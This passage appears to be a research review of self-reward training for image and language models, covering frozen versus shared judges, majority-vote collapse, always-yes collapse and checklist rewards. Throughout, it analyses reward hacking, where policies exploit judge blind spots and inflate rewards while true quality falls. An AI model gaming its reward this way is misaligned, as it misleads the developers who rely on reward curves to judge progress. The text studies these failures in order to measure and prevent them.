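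Real judges also reject some right answers, so repeated checks can do harm. If every right answer has an 80% chance of passing each check, independently, right answers pass a single check 10 points more often than wrong ones, but only 41% of them pass all four checks, compared with 44% of wrong ones. A reward that required all four passes would therefore teach the model the wrong answers.

Majority voting doesn't solve the problem. The judge still accepts the 40% of wrong answers that it always accepts, and an error that passes a single verdict half the time also passes a majority vote half the time. So 70% of wrong answers get through whether the judge votes once or five times. In a simulation in *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the benefit of a majority vote over five verdicts shrank as their errors became more alike, from 11 points of balanced accuracy to zero when the errors were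 fully shared.

Jin and colleagues tried nine votes with real models, to match the number of calls that MirageCheck makes. The votes accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck on the same cases. They set the judge to always choose its most probable words, so the nine verdicts should be nearly identical, and this isn't a full test of repeated sampling. The result does show that the extra calls alone don't explain MirageCheck's advantage.

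It remains unclear how large the always-accepted group is for a real model. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data and, in July 2026, knew of no measurement on a real generator and judge. The theory implies that the remedy is to use a judge whose errors differ from the generator's, perhaps one from another model family or with access to other evidence. The cross-family results for text are consistent with this.

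### A test on general images

Researchers could settle the question for general images by repeating VeriMap's cross-checking on everyday photographs, with right answers included from the start. Each model would judge its own answers and the other models' answers, and people would confirm which were right. Some of the models should be ones trained on self-reward, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and BAGEL, and they should judge with the same prompts or likelihood scores that served as the reward. For image generation, the models would score one another's pictures, and people would count objects such as cups in them.

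Measuring *t* and *f* for each question would be most useful, but it requires many sampled answers per question. Researchers could then calculate how often a model's *f* exceeds its *t* on its own answers, and whether this happens less when another model judges the same answers. The sample would have to be larger than in VeriMap's balanced test, where the margin of error on the difference between wrong and right answers was about 14 points for most models. Detecting a difference of 7 points in a single model would take roughly four times as many answers.

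The judge should also give each answer more than one verdict, sampled with some randomness. Two verdicts per wrong answer are enough to estimate how strongly the judge's errors repeat, but finding errors that the judge never catches takes many more. In Han's simulations, five verdicts weren't enough to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but fifty were.

If *f* rarely exceeded *t* on the models' own answers, the critics' mechanism would be real but uncommon in ordinary photographs. If *f* exceeded *t* on a sizeable share of questions, an outside judge with a larger *t* − *f* on those questions would be a better source of reward, even if its overall accuracy were no higher.

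## Does freezing the judge stop the failure?

Training a model on its own verdicts may distort its judgement, so a developer can have a fixed copy of the model do the judging instead. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models on chemistry, gives the usual reason for freezing a judge. A changing reward makes it harder to tell which outputs deserve credit and can destabilise training. However, a fixed copy keeps every mistake the model was already making, so freezing can remove only part of the problem.

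### Two ways for the reward to rise

Chen and Pan distinguish two ways that rewards can become inflated. In exploitation, the judge stays the same and the policy finds outputs that the judge scores too highly. In rewriting, training changes the judge, which may then give a higher score to an output that is no better than before.

A developer could tell them apart by having the original judge and the trained judge score the same two sets of pictures. These average scores are invented:

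| Pictures from | Original judge | Judge after training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| The trained model | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The training log would show the reward rising from 2.0 to 5.0. Under the original judge, the score rises by only 1.0, and some or all of that could be exploitation, which only an outside measure can separate from real improvement. Another 1.5 comes from rewriting, because the trained judge scores the original pictures that much higher than the original judge did. The remaining 0.5 arises because the trained judge raises the scores of the trained model's pictures by more than it raises those of the original pictures. Freezing the judge removes the trained judge's scores, in the right-hand column, but leaves the rise from 2.0 to 3.0.

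### Why stopping the gradient isn't enough

Rewriting might seem to require a training signal that tells the judge to be generous, but Chen and Pan's training has no such signal. In simplified form, each output *y* changes the weights *w* by:

Δw = η · A · ∇log π(y)

Here η is the learning rate, A is the output's advantage and π(y) is the probability that the policy produces that output. If training also followed the gradient through the reward, the formula would have another term, which would change the judge to raise the score. A stop-gradient removes that term by treating A as a fixed number.

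The remaining term still changes *w*, and a shared judge reads *w*. After a small update, its score for any picture *z* changes by about:

ΔR(z) ≈ η · A · ∇R(z) · ∇log π(y)

This is zero only if the weight changes that make *y* more likely have no net effect on the score of *z*, which is unlikely when the same weights help draw and interpret pictures. Suppose a prompt asks for a white truck and the policy draws a white van that scores above average. The update strengthens whatever connects the word "truck" with van-like shapes. If the judge relies on the same connection, the next van will score higher.

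The formula doesn't imply that a shared update harms the judge, and the update could also improve it. Chen and Pan therefore distinguish drift in the scores, which they expect from any shared update, from losing the ability to rank good pictures above bad ones. If a judge added 2 to every score, its scores would have drifted a long way, but the advantages would not change.

### Four versions of one experiment

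Chen and Pan tested both routes on Scale-RAE, which combines a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a 2.4-billion-parameter image network. They ran each of their two self-rewards with a shared judge and with a frozen judge. The semantic reward is the judge's score for "Yes". The denoising reward served as a control because it involves no judgement about the prompt. The policy trained the same adapters in all four versions, so it had the same capacity to learn.

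Each version ran five times with different random seeds, for 2,000 updates per run. Each update used 12 pictures for a new caption from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The measures of quality were GenEval, DPG-Bench and a panel that averaged the scores of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, none of which influenced training.

| Reward | Judge | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
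| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.85 |
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.91 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | – | 0.56 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | – | 0.60 |

The benchmark columns show changes in points from starting scores of 49.5 and 76.9. Diversity measures how much the pictures for one prompt differ, with the untrained model at 1.

Freezing the semantic judge didn't prevent self-verifier capture. In all five runs with a frozen judge, the self-reward rose while the panel's score fell, and about four-fifths of the GenEval loss remained. The shared and frozen versions differed by 1.8 points on GenEval and 0.9 on DPG-Bench, which is not much more than chance could produce, since the standard errors for a similar set of runs were 1.0 and 0.4. The benchmarks are therefore clear evidence of exploitation but weak evidence of rewriting.

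The pictures still looked normal but matched their prompts less well. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer instead, and a white truck became a van. The loss isn't just an artefact of automatic scoring, because human raters saw it too. Three people compared pictures for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made which. Excluding ties, they found the original model's picture more faithful to the prompt in 68% of comparisons with the frozen-judge version and 74% with the shared-judge version. They had no clear preference on visual quality. When they found the trained model's picture less faithful, the most common complaint was the wrong action or pose, at 41% for the frozen-judge version and 44% for the shared-judge version. Only 14% and 15% involved a wrong count.

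The denoising runs show that sharing weights with a judge doesn't always cause capture, since GenEval hardly changed in either version. But this control is less informative than it looks, because the denoising reward rose by only 0.2, compared with 3.79 for the shared semantic reward, so the policy may not have optimised it enough to expose its flaws. Training on the denoising reward also made the pictures for each prompt much more alike.

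### Did the shared judge itself get worse?

Chen and Pan's first evidence for rewriting is the gap between self-reward and outside quality. For each run, they subtracted the change in the panel's score from the change in the self-reward, after putting both on a standard scale. The gap was 4.85 to 6.51 in the five runs with a shared judge and 1.93 to 2.99 in the five with a frozen judge. If sharing made no difference, the chance that all five shared runs would have larger gaps than all five frozen runs would be 1 in 252.

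This gap could also appear if the judge had merely added the same amount to every score. To test whether the judge had lost its ability to rank pictures, the researchers prepared 300 prompts before training, each with one picture that matched it and one that didn't. They used these pairs to measure the judge's AUC, which is the chance that it scores the matching picture higher and would be 0.5 if the judge were guessing.

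The original judge had an AUC of 0.812, so it already misranked almost one pair in five. The shared judge's AUC fell to between 0.610 and 0.669 (median 0.630). The frozen judge stayed at 0.812 because neither its weights nor the pictures had changed. The shared judge did worst when the bad picture was a near miss, with a median AUC of 0.585. This is worrying because a policy's pictures for one prompt often differ only in small details.

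A separate set of runs varied how closely the semantic judge followed the policy.

| Judge | Loss of AUC | Change in panel score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| Moving average of the weights | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Shared for 250 steps, then frozen | 0.056 | −0.54 |
| Frozen throughout | 0 | −0.58 |

The judge lost less ranking ability when it followed the policy less closely, which is good evidence that the updates caused the damage. The panel's score also fell less, but even with a frozen judge it fell by more than three times the 0.17 that Chen and Pan allow for chance. Freezing prevents about half of the damage on this measure and a fifth on GenEval, so the value of freezing depends on which outside measure one trusts.

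### Why a frozen judge goes stale

A frozen judge can become less useful as the policy changes. Chen and Pan found that the correlation between the judge's ranking of the current policy's pictures and the panel's ranking fell from 0.76 at the start of training to 0.18 at the end, although the judge's AUC on the old pictures was still 0.812.

Training on a judge's scores is likely to make those scores less informative. Suppose the judge checks whether a picture contains a cat and a window, but not which way the cat is facing. At first, many pictures lack one of the objects, so the judge can rank them correctly. Once nearly every picture has both, quality depends mostly on which way the cat is facing, and the judge's scores are little better than noise.

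The panel is also made of fallible networks, so 0.18 doesn't measure agreement with the truth. But the panel still worked on the trained model's pictures. In comparisons between the original and trained models, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time for the frozen-judge version and 82% for the shared one.

Chen and Pan tested occasional updates to the judge by training Scale-RAE for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they had the judge label the current policy's pictures, trained it on those labels and froze it again. Its agreement with the panel recovered after each update, but the peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth, and agreement declined again within every round. Training a judge on its own labels can't correct errors it fails to detect, such as a cat facing the wrong way.

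Updating the judge with outside evidence can work much better. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes *VeriFine*, in which an agent revises a judge's scoring rules for reasoning about driving and asks human experts to settle disagreements. The judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85.

Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original model didn't solve the problem either. Chen and Pan tried penalty strengths from zero upwards in runs with a shared judge. None of the 35 runs reached their self-reward target while keeping the panel's score within the 0.17 margin. Weak penalties allowed the quality loss, and strong ones prevented most of the learning. The target is questionable, because a rise in self-reward may be inflation rather than learning. But the result makes sense, because the original model could plausibly have drawn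 the captured pictures.

The failure also occurred in Show-o2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a different design. When the judge followed the policy for 250 steps and then stayed fixed, Show-o2's GenEval score fell from 73.0 to 69.4 and its DPG-Bench score from 85.0 to 82.1. This confirms that capture can happen in another model, but Chen and Pan didn't compare shared and frozen judges on Show-o2, so the result doesn't show how much of the capture comes from each route.

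### Always-yes collapse in a language model

Dash and colleagues found a much larger difference between shared and frozen judges in a text-only experiment. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. The reward came from yes-or-no verdicts on a checklist. They tested it on IFEval, which uses simple rules to check whether a response meets such requirements.

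When the model being trained also judged its own responses, with no safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The judge came to accept almost every response on almost every item, so the reward rose while the responses got worse. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse and give two causes for it.

The first is correlated priors: the generator and the judge start with the same biases, so the judge may be most overconfident about the responses the generator is most likely to produce. A test on other models' responses could miss this.

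The second is gradient coupling. When the same weights generate and judge the responses, the measured reward can rise because the responses improve or because the judge becomes more permissive, and the objective doesn't favour either. The full method counters this with labelled judging examples and a penalty on permissive verdicts.

This gradient coupling may be indirect. In ordinary GRPO, the reward is a fixed number, so no gradient directly rewards the judge for saying yes. The judge could still become more permissive as a side effect of training the generator, as in Chen and Pan's experiment. Training would create a direct incentive if it also reinforced the judge's own yes answers. Dash and colleagues say that the two roles were "optimized jointly using the verifier's own reward signal", which does not make clear whether this happened.

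A judge that accepts everything also can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from equal rewards, so accuracy would stop changing. To lose 19 points, the model must have learned from verdicts that favoured worse responses, probably before the judge accepted everything. Dash and colleagues didn't track the judge on a fixed set of responses, which could have shown when this happened.

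Another experiment used the untrained model as a fixed judge, which removes gradient coupling but leaves the correlated priors. After 200 steps, the IFEval score was 73.83%, almost unchanged from the start. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and the same checklists, it reached 82.41%, so the policy could learn, and the lack of improvement came from the frozen copy's verdicts.

### Why one frozen judge did harm and the other didn't

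Freezing the judge removed only part of the damage in Chen and Pan's experiment but apparently all of it in Dash and colleagues'. The form of the reward may partly explain the difference. A lenient judge that answers yes to every item provides no signal, but Scale-RAE's judge gave a continuous score, which almost always differs between pictures. Four pictures with scores of 8.01, 8.02, 8.03 and 8.04 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as if the scores had been 1, 2, 3 and 4. GRPO therefore turns even meaningless differences into full-sized updates. Neither paper tested this explanation.

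The policy also has to find a blind spot before it can exploit it. In a text-only experiment, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge built to accept any mathematical answer that wasn't in the required box. A policy primed to produce such answers began exploiting the flaw by step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. An unprimed policy produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited the flaw. The blind spot in Scale-RAE may have been easier to find, since wrong poses and viewpoints are ordinary mistakes that the model probably made from the start.

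In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics with frozen judges. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but accuracy rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. There was little to gain, since even training on correct labels improved the larger policy by only 5.4 points and the smaller one by no detectable amount. Hacking was less severe when the judge had a higher AUC, although Wang couldn't fully separate this effect from that of the gap in ability between policy and judge.

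Some of the difference between the two main studies may come from how they were run. Dash and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each setting, which could hide harm that a frozen judge did at other rates. They also evaluated the frozen judge after 200 steps and the shared one after 400, so the comparison isn't matched. Chen and Pan used five seeds and the same settings throughout, which makes their comparison much more reliable. But both papers are preprints, and each comparison used a single model with no more than 7 billion parameters.

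Freezing the judge isn't always harmful. In the text-only experiments of *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward from a frozen judge stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout 100 steps. The judge had first been calibrated on answers from four other models. Because the run was short, it is weak evidence about whether a frozen judge becomes stale over thousands of steps.

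A changing judge is not always worse than a frozen one. Pan and colleagues' GvU improved X-Omni with a shared judge, although the reward came from the judge reading the prompt back, not from a score for "Yes". *RecurSE* (2026) trained a text-only model to judge responses against a rubric, supervised by a checker with the same weights. A frozen checker stopped helping early, but the model kept improving with the shared one. Sharing is probably easier in this case because the model was learning to judge, so an update that improved it could also improve the checker. In *J-Zero* (2026), the version with a frozen judge kept up until the policy reached the limit of what the judge could evaluate, then fell behind. The judge was a separate reward model, so this result is evidence for updating the judge, but not for sharing weights with it.

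The question put to the judge can matter more than whether its weights change. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a text-only model on a judge's opinion of its answers, and the judge went from accepting 65% of wrong answers to accepting 89%. When the judge had to solve each problem without seeing the proposed answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But in a related test, the judge model answered correctly 97% of the time when it had to commit to an answer before judging. Vision-language models in the VeriMap audit usually repeated their mistake when they solved a medical question again, so having the judge solve the problem itself may not work nearly as well for images.

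### An experiment that would decide

The best test would train one vision-language model on questions with known answers and use those answers only to measure correctness, so the measurement would not depend on outside scorers. The reward would come from the model's own verdicts, either as yes or no or as a continuous score for "Yes". Each kind of reward would be tested with a shared judge and with a frozen one, and all four setups would need the same learning rate, number of steps and set of seeds.

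The researchers would measure *t* and *f* at regular intervals, both on a fixed set of answers collected before training and on the policy's latest answers. If *t* − *f* fell on the fixed set, training would have made the shared judge worse. If it fell only on the latest answers, the policy would have started producing answers that the judge couldn't assess. If a frozen judge did harm with continuous scores but not with yes-or-no verdicts, the form of the reward would explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Repeating the test on questions where *t* − *f* starts high, near zero and below zero would show how good a frozen judge has to be before its verdicts are worth training on.

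## How wrong can a self-reward be and still teach?

A judge can make many mistakes and still be worth training on. Each update combines the rewards for many outputs, so scattered errors partly cancel out, while errors that follow a pattern add up. The number of errors therefore matters less than whether they follow a pattern. Most of the evidence comes from text-only models, and the experiments below also used text-only models unless images are mentioned.

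### Random errors mostly cost time

In the simplest case, the judge's errors are independent, so *t* and *f* stay the same whatever else the answers contain. Rad and colleagues conclude that such errors change how fast the model learns but not the outcome, as long as *t* exceeds *f*. The share of wrong answers still shrinks towards zero, as it would with a perfect verifier.

Their formula for GRPO also gives the size of the delay. The table shows how long training would take to cut the share of wrong answers to one question from 50% to 10%, if *t* and *f* stayed fixed.

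| Verifier | t | f | t − f | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Invented example from the opening section | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| Average self-judge in the VeriMap audit | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 10 |

A self-judge as poor as VeriMap's average could therefore still teach, but it would need about ten times as much training, and a rise of just over 0.10 in *f* would be enough to reverse the direction of learning. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that both rates may change during training, in which case the formula gives only the direction at that moment.

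False rejections slow learning more late in training. Doubling the training time eventually cuts the share of wrong answers to about a quarter of its previous value with a perfect verifier, but only to about half with one that makes any false rejections. When nearly every answer is right, most reward differences within a group come from right answers that the judge rejected by mistake, and the model learns nothing from these differences.

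### Errors within a group are often related

Real errors may not be independent, since the answers in a GRPO group are all to the same question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each of 24,998 mathematics questions eight times and used four simple programs to compare the answers with the answer key. Such programs can reject a right answer because of its form, for example 0.5 where the key has 1/2, and answers to the same question tend to take the same form.

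Xin estimated a correlation of 0.530 between the errors in a group. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent verdicts:

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70

By this measure, eight verdicts contain as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.469 for fractions and 0.685 for square roots.

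But this is weak evidence about verifiers. Some questions are harder than others, which would make the verdicts in a group alike even if the verifier's errors on each question were independent, and Xin doesn't separate this effect from correlated errors. The estimate also comes from the programs' own verdicts, so it isn't clear how Xin told a verifier's error from a wrong answer. Xin also didn't train a model on the rewards.

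Related errors don't always push training the wrong way. If a program rejects all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. But a self-judge's errors may depend on the answer. In the photograph with seven cups, a judge that always overlooks the half-hidden cup would accept all five answers of 6 and reject all three answers of 7, which would train the model to answer 6. Majority voting has the same effect whenever the most common answer is wrong.

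### More votes can't correct a wrong majority

Majority voting is the best-studied self-reward and the most extreme. When the most common answer is right, it rewards every right answer and no wrong ones, so *t* − *f* is 1. When the most common answer is wrong, *t* is 0 and *f* is the share of wrong answers that match it, so *t* − *f* is negative, and it is −1 if all the wrong answers are the same. On a yes-or-no question, the reward therefore favours right answers only if more than half of the samples are right.

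A vote can go wrong because the model usually gets the question wrong, or because a small sample happened to contain too many mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two causes. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that one sample is right and *m* the number of samples. The chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's usual answer is at most:

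exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This chance shrinks quickly as *m* grows, but the vote then settles on the model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. The table gives the approximate probability that the vote is right.

| Number of samples | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 33 | 88% | 12% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When the reward is based on a majority vote among the model's own answers, more samples make it worse on questions that the model usually gets wrong. The votes can't identify these questions, because nearly all the samples can agree on a wrong answer. If a question has many possible answers, though, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. For example, if the correct answer is 19, it wins when 30% of the samples give it and the rest are spread thinly over other numbers.

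Voting still improved most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested. They trained five models on six benchmarks using TTRL, a method that trains on votes about the test questions without using the correct answers. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. Qwen2.5-7B improved on every benchmark, but Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro.

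Wrong majorities alone can't explain that fall, because Wang and colleagues' own method also learned from the 1.5B model's samples and reached 45.3%. It made more cautious updates where the vote was close and replayed answers that the samples had once all agreed on. How a developer trains on the votes can therefore matter as much as how accurate the votes are.

### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

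Training a model on its own votes sometimes corrects a wrong answer, even though voting rewards the answer the model already gives most often. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports training Qwen3-4B-Base on votes for 20 steps, then testing it on 134 difficult mathematics problems held out from training. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. Training corrected 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would be expected to change.

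This happens because each update combines many questions and changes weights that all of them share. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch of 256 questions, the majority answer was wrong on 76. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the combined update would still make right answers more likely on 82% of those 76. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the main danger is that many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

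They express this as a formula for the misdirected part of the update, R, measured relative to the size of the update that correct labels would give:

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of those questions with wrong labels. The typical size of one question's contribution with correct labels is s_g, and the typical size of the error that a wrong label introduces is s_e. The terms ρ_g and ρ_e measure how closely the contributions and errors, respectively, align from one question to another.

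A larger batch reduces the effect of scattered errors but not of shared ones. Suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.0079, the value measured for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. If the errors don't align at all, R falls from 0.32 with a batch of 256 questions to 0.12 with 2,560. If ρ_e is 0.042, about what Wilson and colleagues measured when the errors followed a common rule, R rises from 0.65 to 0.69 over the same increase in batch size.

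One experiment corrupted the correct rewards for the same set of responses in two ways. The first flipped rewards at random, and the second marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct. The table shows how closely each resulting update agreed with the update from the correct rewards, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. The estimates correct for sampling noise, so they can slightly exceed 1.

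| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The same number of errors can therefore be almost harmless or reverse the update. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these responses but still scored 0.997, and its agreement was statistically indistinguishable from 1 on all five models tested. The result for random flips also matches Rad and colleagues' analysis, because randomly flipping a share ε of the rewards multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε, which equals *t* − *f* for a verifier with such flips.

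This may be a problem for rewards based on verdicts. Wilson and colleagues tested rewards that favour one kind of response on every question, though not a model's verdicts on its own answers. A reward for confidence, adjusted for length, scored 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models. A self-judge that overrates confident or long answers would make similar errors throughout the batch. That could help explain why models learned less from verdicts than from votes in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

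The measurements also leave out some of the most harmful votes. When every sampled answer to a question is wrong, a vote can reinforce the most common mistake. Correct labels give no update in that case, so Wilson and colleagues couldn't make the comparison and excluded the question.

Their training runs did include these questions, and correct labels worked better. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct labels. Single-answer accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct labels. Voting mainly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently. The errors at different training steps were also slightly aligned, with an average agreement of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. This could build up over a run much longer than 20 steps.

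### How voting collapses

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and found that voting often improved accuracy at first but sharply reduced it in longer runs. As accuracy fell, each batch contained fewer different answers, until the model gave the same answer to whole batches of unrelated problems. Doing so earns the highest possible voting reward, because the model always agrees with itself. Gupta and Joshi's review includes a run that ended at 2.4% accuracy.

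For the methods that collapsed, Ye and colleagues report results from the best point in training, chosen using a validation set. By that point, voting had raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average over nine benchmarks from 24.0 to 32.6, compared with 35.6 for training with correct labels. Voting can therefore teach a model a lot before it fails, but a developer without labels would struggle to know when to stop.

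The OM-GRPO paper attributes the collapse to a reward that depends only on the final answer, which lets the model increase its reward by making common answer tokens more likely, whatever the question. OM-GRPO still rewards agreement but stops the update from acting directly on the answer tokens, so that it trains only the reasoning before them. The method averaged 35.2 on the same benchmarks and didn't collapse. It also uses a softer reward and extra comparisons between responses, so some of the improvement may come from those.

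The number of training problems seems to matter too. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Ding explains this with a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here zᵢ measures how strongly the policy prefers one answer to problem *i*. The parameter uᵢ affects only that problem, while *v* shifts the answers to all problems the same way, with a strength set by λ. In a language model, *v* might represent a general preference for short answers or for a particular number.

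Voting makes the policy more confident about each problem, and once it is confident, a small shift in *v* can't change its answer. With N problems, each gets only 1/N of the training, so this takes longer as N grows. But all the problems contribute to *v*, and a small chance shift in it grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. If there are enough problems, the shift becomes large enough to change the undecided answers before the policy has settled them, and every problem ends up with the same answer. This happens above a critical number of problems:

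N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

δ is the size of the initial chance shift, and G shrinks as the policy's initial confidence rises. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a policy that initially gave its preferred answer 62% of the time, the critical number was about 536. Above that number, the policy collapsed even though the initial majority was right on 80% of the problems. A policy that initially gave its preferred answer more than about 79% of the time never collapsed.

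Ding also trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse in every run, and adding it back made collapse return. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but developers can't yet use the theory to work out how many problems are safe. Predictions based on the untrained network were right in only 71% of cases, which is no better than always predicting collapse.

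Ding's result seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' advice to use fresh and varied questions. Both could be right, because Wilson and colleagues studied short runs, where a shared shift may not have had time to grow. Ding also finds that using more problems needn't cause collapse if becoming confident about one problem makes the model more confident about its existing answers to others. No experiment has yet compared the two accounts in the same long run.

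### Votes about images

Voting has the same weakness in MM-UPT, which introduced it to multimodal reasoning, and in VisPlay. On yes-or-no questions about a picture, the vote is right only when more than half of the samples are. VisPlay's reasoner improved even though an estimated 28% to 39% of its pseudo-labels were wrong. This fits Wilson and colleagues' account if the mistakes varied from question to question.

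But mistakes about images may be more alike than mistakes in mathematics. A model that overlooks half-hidden objects will undercount on many questions, and a larger batch won't cancel that error. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that correlated errors become a greater risk as rewards depend less on independent evidence. Measuring how correlated a vision-language model's errors are across questions would show whether this is a serious problem for images.

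### Dividing one verdict into several

A developer can also reduce random error by asking for several narrow verdicts on each response. Dash and colleagues analyse this for their checklists, where the reward is the share of *K* requirements that the verifier accepts. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of up to 1/4. If the *K* verdicts are independent, their average has a variance of at most 1/(4K).

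The disadvantage is that partial credit introduces a bias. If a response has to meet all six requirements to count as right, one that meets five should earn 0, but a checklist gives it about 5/6. Dash and colleagues' theorem sets out when the benefit outweighs this cost. Let *t* and *f* be the acceptance rates for whole responses, and *t′* and *f′* the rates for single items. For a response that meets every requirement, the checklist is guaranteed to give an update at least as close to the ideal one if *t′* is at least as high as *t*. For a response that fails but meets a share Δ of the requirements, the condition is:

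(f′ + (t′ − f′)Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ f

For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap *t* − *f* was 0.139 for whole responses and 0.590 for single items. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gaps were 0.261 and 0.572. Applying the smaller verifier's rates to a checklist of six items gives the expected squared error of the reward:

| Response | One verdict | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all six requirements | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Meets two | 0.34 | 0.26 |
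| Meets five | 0.34 | 0.62 |

The checklist is far better at recognising a complete success, but it scores near misses too high. This may do little harm in GRPO, because responses that meet all six requirements still receive a higher average reward (about 0.87) than those that meet five (about 0.77).

The calculation assumes that the six verdicts are independent, but verdicts from the same model may not be. If they were as closely correlated as the errors in Xin's groups, averaging all six would reduce the error only as much as averaging about 1.6 independent verdicts. The narrower questions could still help.

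Training with GPT-OSS-20B raised the policy's IFEval score from 73.9% to 84.2% with checklists and to 80.8% with single verdicts. So the model learned a good deal even with a gap of 0.139. With GPT-OSS-120B, single verdicts (85.6%) did slightly better than checklists (85.0%), although the measured gap was much smaller for whole responses.

The gap is therefore an imperfect guide to how much a model will learn from a reward. One reason may be that Dash and colleagues measured the gap against simple rules about form. If a verifier rejects a list of science fiction books because one of them isn't science fiction, the rejection counts as an error under those rules, even though it may be reasonable.

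### Conditions for learning from an imperfect reward

These results suggest several conditions under which a faulty self-reward is likely to teach more than it damages:

- The model sometimes finds the right answer already. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, a question that the model never answers correctly stays that way, because training has no right answer to reinforce. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that learning from other questions may sometimes get round this.
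- The judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones among the policy's current answers. Rad and colleagues' experiments with Python code support this threshold for random errors.
- The errors differ from question to question. Flipping 20% of rewards at random left the direction of Wilson and colleagues' update unchanged, while flipping the same share by length removed most of its agreement with the correct one.
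- When the reward comes from votes, the right answer is usually the most common one. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B started with accuracies of 0.8% and 0.3%, and both collapsed when Wang and colleagues trained them with TTRL.
- The votes come from the current policy. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen copy of the original model were nearly as accurate as current votes but reproduced much less of the correct update.
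- The run ends before the answers become uniform, or the training method prevents this. Ye and colleagues' count of different answers per batch gives a warning that needs no labels, but Ding's small network could still fall to chance accuracy when its answers were evenly balanced.
- Checklist items match what the task requires. With GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, Dash and colleagues' policy reached 75.1% after 200 steps when the untrained policy had written the checklists, 82.4% when DeepSeek-R1 had written them, and 85.9% with the true requirements.

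## How much outside evidence does the loop need?

A model can supply most of its own reward during training while anchors, which are scores or labels from outside the model, correct its errors. An anchor can come from a person, an answer key, a program or another network. Self-reward would be pointless if every output had an anchor, so the practical question is how few anchors are enough.

### Checking outputs at random

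Suppose a developer picks a share *a* of the outputs at random and replaces the judge's verdicts on them with correct ones. The gap between the true and false acceptance rates becomes:

(1 − a)(t − f) + a

The judge that usually overlooks the half-hidden cup has a gap of −0.2. Correcting one verdict in six brings the gap to zero, and correcting more than that makes the average update favour the right answer. A judge with a gap of −0.5 needs corrections on more than a third of its verdicts. A majority vote has a gap of −1 on a question where the wrong answers are all the same and outnumber the right ones, so more than half of its verdicts need correcting.

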